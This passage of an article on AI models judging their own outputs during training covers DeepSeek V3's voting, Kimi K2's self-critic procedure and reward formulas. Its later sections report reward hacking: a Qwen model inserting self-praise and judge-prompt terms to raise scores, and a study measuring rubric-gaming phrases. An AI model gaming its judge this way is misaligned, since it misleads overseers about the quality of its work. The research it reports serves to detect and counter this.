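| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 96.1 | 76.1 | 88.1 | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 96.4 | 79.7 | 91.1 | 87.6 | 88.7 |

Voting helped most with reasoning and not at all with ordinary chat. Voting can't remove a preference that V3 shows in every vote. RewardBench is also older than V3 and contains none of V3's responses, so these figures don't show how well V3 judges its own responses.

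DeepSeek also used rules and test cases to reward V3's answers in mathematics and code. It trained a reward model from fine-tuned checkpoints of V3, so this model was closely related to the policy but separate from it. DeepSeek used the reward model to compare free-form answers with reference answers, and to score creative writing without a reference answer. It doesn't explain how it divided open-ended questions between the reward model and V3's votes. People also checked the answers to non-reasoning questions in V3's fine-tuning data.

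The judge prompt in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) requires the judge to write its own answer before comparing two responses. Answering first worked well in Zhou's arithmetic experiment, but open-ended questions have no final answers to match, so the judge still has to decide which differences matter. The prompt doesn't identify the judge, so it is evidence of how DeepSeek asks for verdicts, not of self-judgement.

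### Kimi K2's procedure step by step

Moonshot gives a fuller description in the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). The procedure has five parts:

1. During fine-tuning, K2 learns to judge from public and in-house preference data.
2. K2 writes several responses to each open-ended prompt.
3. K2, now acting as the critic, compares the responses in pairs and ranks them. Its rubrics cover general values such as clarity, prohibitions meant to prevent reward hacking, and criteria that Moonshot's staff wrote for particular kinds of prompt.
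4. Reinforcement learning makes the higher-ranked responses more likely.
5. K2 also answers problems that a program can check, and Moonshot uses the results to keep training the critic.

In its launch announcement, Moonshot states that its Kimi model "acts as its own critic". Moonshot doesn't specify whether the policy and the critic share one set of weights or are two copies.

The update in step 4 is closely related to the exact solution of the RLHF objective. For each response $y_i$, training minimises

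$$\Big(r(x,y_i) - \bar r(x) - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\Big)^2,$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the responses to that prompt and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote them. The loss is zero when $\pi(y_i \mid x) = \pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)\, e^{(r - \bar r)/\tau}$. This is the familiar formula with $\tau$ in place of $\beta$ and the average reward standing in for the constant $\beta \log Z$. Since the reference model is the previous policy, $\tau$ limits only how fast K2 moves.

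Moonshot doesn't explain how a ranking becomes a numerical reward. *AudioRSI* (2026), a research paper on models that reason about sound, gives a rule for a critic that is a copy of the policy. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and each response's reward is its average over all its comparisons. With four responses, a response that wins two comparisons and ties the third gets $2.5/3 \approx 0.83$.

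Under this rule, the average reward for a prompt is always 0.5, because the two sides of every comparison share one point. A critic that approves of everything therefore produces only ties, and making it more lenient doesn't raise the policy's reward. This avoids the failure that Dash and colleagues saw. However, the average reward can't show whether the policy is improving. A critic that prefers longer responses will also still favour them. Moonshot limits length separately, by cutting off and penalising responses that exceed a token budget for the type of task.

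Step 5 is the least certain part of the design. If K2 writes two solutions to an equation and only one is right, the critic can learn to prefer that one, even if the other reads better. As the policy changes, new solutions keep the critic's training up to date. Moonshot says this improves the critic's judgement on tasks without checkable answers. It may well make the critic more careful about reasoning and facts, but the critic can't learn from equations which of two condolence letters is kinder. For that it depends on the preference data and the rubrics, which come at least partly from people.

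### Judges that developers don't identify

In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot extended this approach to coding agents, search agents and agents that produce finished documents or designs. Language-model judges score their work, in addition to the rewards from automatic checks. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics to make reward hacking harder. It doesn't say whether K2.5 is its own judge, but it names the judge in one case, where the older K2 assessed answers to visual puzzles. K2.5 started from a late K2 checkpoint, so its predecessor was the judge in that case. Moonshot's practice may have changed again by July 2026, when it published *Kimi K3* (2026).

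When a model does the scoring, its standards may still come from people. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, discusses Baichuan-M2, a medical model whose developers combined a simulated patient with a program that generates rubrics. The survey classes the model's reward as human-grounded because medical records, real conversations and rubric standards determine which responses the evaluator scores highly.

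There is less evidence about current models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* and Google's *RLAIF vs. RLHF* report experiments, and OpenAI's InstructGPT paper dates from 2022. None of these papers shows how the companies train the models they sell now.

### Policies that praise their own work

One of K2's rubrics prohibits opening a response with a compliment to the user or the question, and another prohibits explaining why the response is good. For tasks with detailed instructions, Moonshot also added a check for false claims of having followed an instruction. Moonshot doesn't report how often K2 did any of these things.

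Alibaba's Qwen Team reports in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) that a model learned to raise its scores from a judge without making its predictions more accurate. The model predicts what a computer environment will return after an agent's action, such as the text a terminal will display after a command. A language-model judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. During training, the predictions began to include phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and to repeat key terms from the judge's prompt. The team doesn't identify the judge, so this may not be self-judgement.

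The team responded in three ways. For part of the data, a program checked the prediction and gave a reward of 0 or 25. The judge's prompt separated predictable content from the rest and required the predictable content to match exactly, so praise inserted there earned nothing. Finally, a program extracted the prediction before judging, so the judge never saw the policy's reasoning.

The program's verdict provides limited protection. The team multiplied the judge's average score by five, for a maximum of 25, and combined the judge's and program's scores in a ratio of 9 to 1. If these are the weights in a sum, passing the program's check adds 2.5 points to the reward, while praise that raises all five of the judge's scores by one point adds 4.5, whether or not the prediction is right. Hiding the reasoning doesn't prevent praise in the prediction itself from influencing the judge. The exact-match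 rule addresses the problem more directly, but only for content that has one correct form.

Changing the judge's question didn't work well either. Training progressed slowly when the team asked the judge whether the current prediction or the starting model's was closer to the real output. It barely progressed when they asked whether a prediction could have come from a real environment, because the judge too often rejected accurate predictions.

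*OPD Before RL* (2026) measures how much self-praise can inflate a score. In this research study, two versions of a model trained on science questions, with Qwen3-32B judging their answers against rubrics. Before that training, the first version had learned to imitate responses that a teacher wrote to satisfy the rubrics. The second had learned from a teacher by on-policy distillation, the method DeepSeek used to combine its specialists.

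| Preparation before reinforcement learning | Responses with suspicious phrases | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating finished responses | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| On-policy distillation | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

The suspicious phrases mentioned the rubric or described the response's own correctness, structure or length. The researchers told the same judge to give no credit for such claims, then had it regrade only the responses that contained them. In the first version, these responses lost an average of 0.57 points; the whole set had previously scored 0.83. The judge could evidently recognise empty claims when told to ignore them. The comparison also shows that the same judge and reward can produce very different amounts of reward hacking, depending on what the policy tends to write beforehand.

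Moonshot warns that K2's rubrics may favour confident responses. The rubrics penalise disclaimers such as "this may not be accurate" along with self-praise, and they reward a single clear answer when a user asks for a recommendation. As a result, K2 may sometimes overstate its certainty.

### How much self-judgement contributed

These reports show that developers use self-judgement in some of the largest open models, alongside automatic checks and human data. They give much less evidence of how much it helps. DeepSeek says that self-feedback significantly improved V3's results in subjective evaluations, but gives no figures. V3's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 70.0%, up from 50.5% for V2.5. But V3 also has nearly three times as many parameters and learned from different data, so the difference could have many causes.

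In the same report, DeepSeek compares V2.5 trained with and without R1's worked solutions, but it makes no such comparison for self-judgement. Training on the solutions raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.6% to 83.2% and made responses about twice as long. An equivalent test of self-judgement would need only one additional training run, although it would be harder to score because people would have to compare the responses.

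K2's results also don't isolate the effect of self-critique. In Moonshot's own tests with Chinese prompts, K2 beat ChatGPT-4o 65.4% of the time and lost 17.0%. On the public LMSYS Arena, where users vote without knowing which model wrote which response, it ranked fifth in July 2025 after more than 3,000 votes. Self-critique is therefore unlikely to have seriously damaged K2's responses. But voters were comparing finished products, and K2 might have ranked just as high with a separate judge or more human labels.

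Such a test for V4 would have to include the distillation stage. DeepSeek would need to retrain the specialists that judged themselves with a conventional reward model instead, then distil a second student from them. Comparing the two sets of specialists directly would take less compute, but it wouldn't show how much of the difference reaches the released model.
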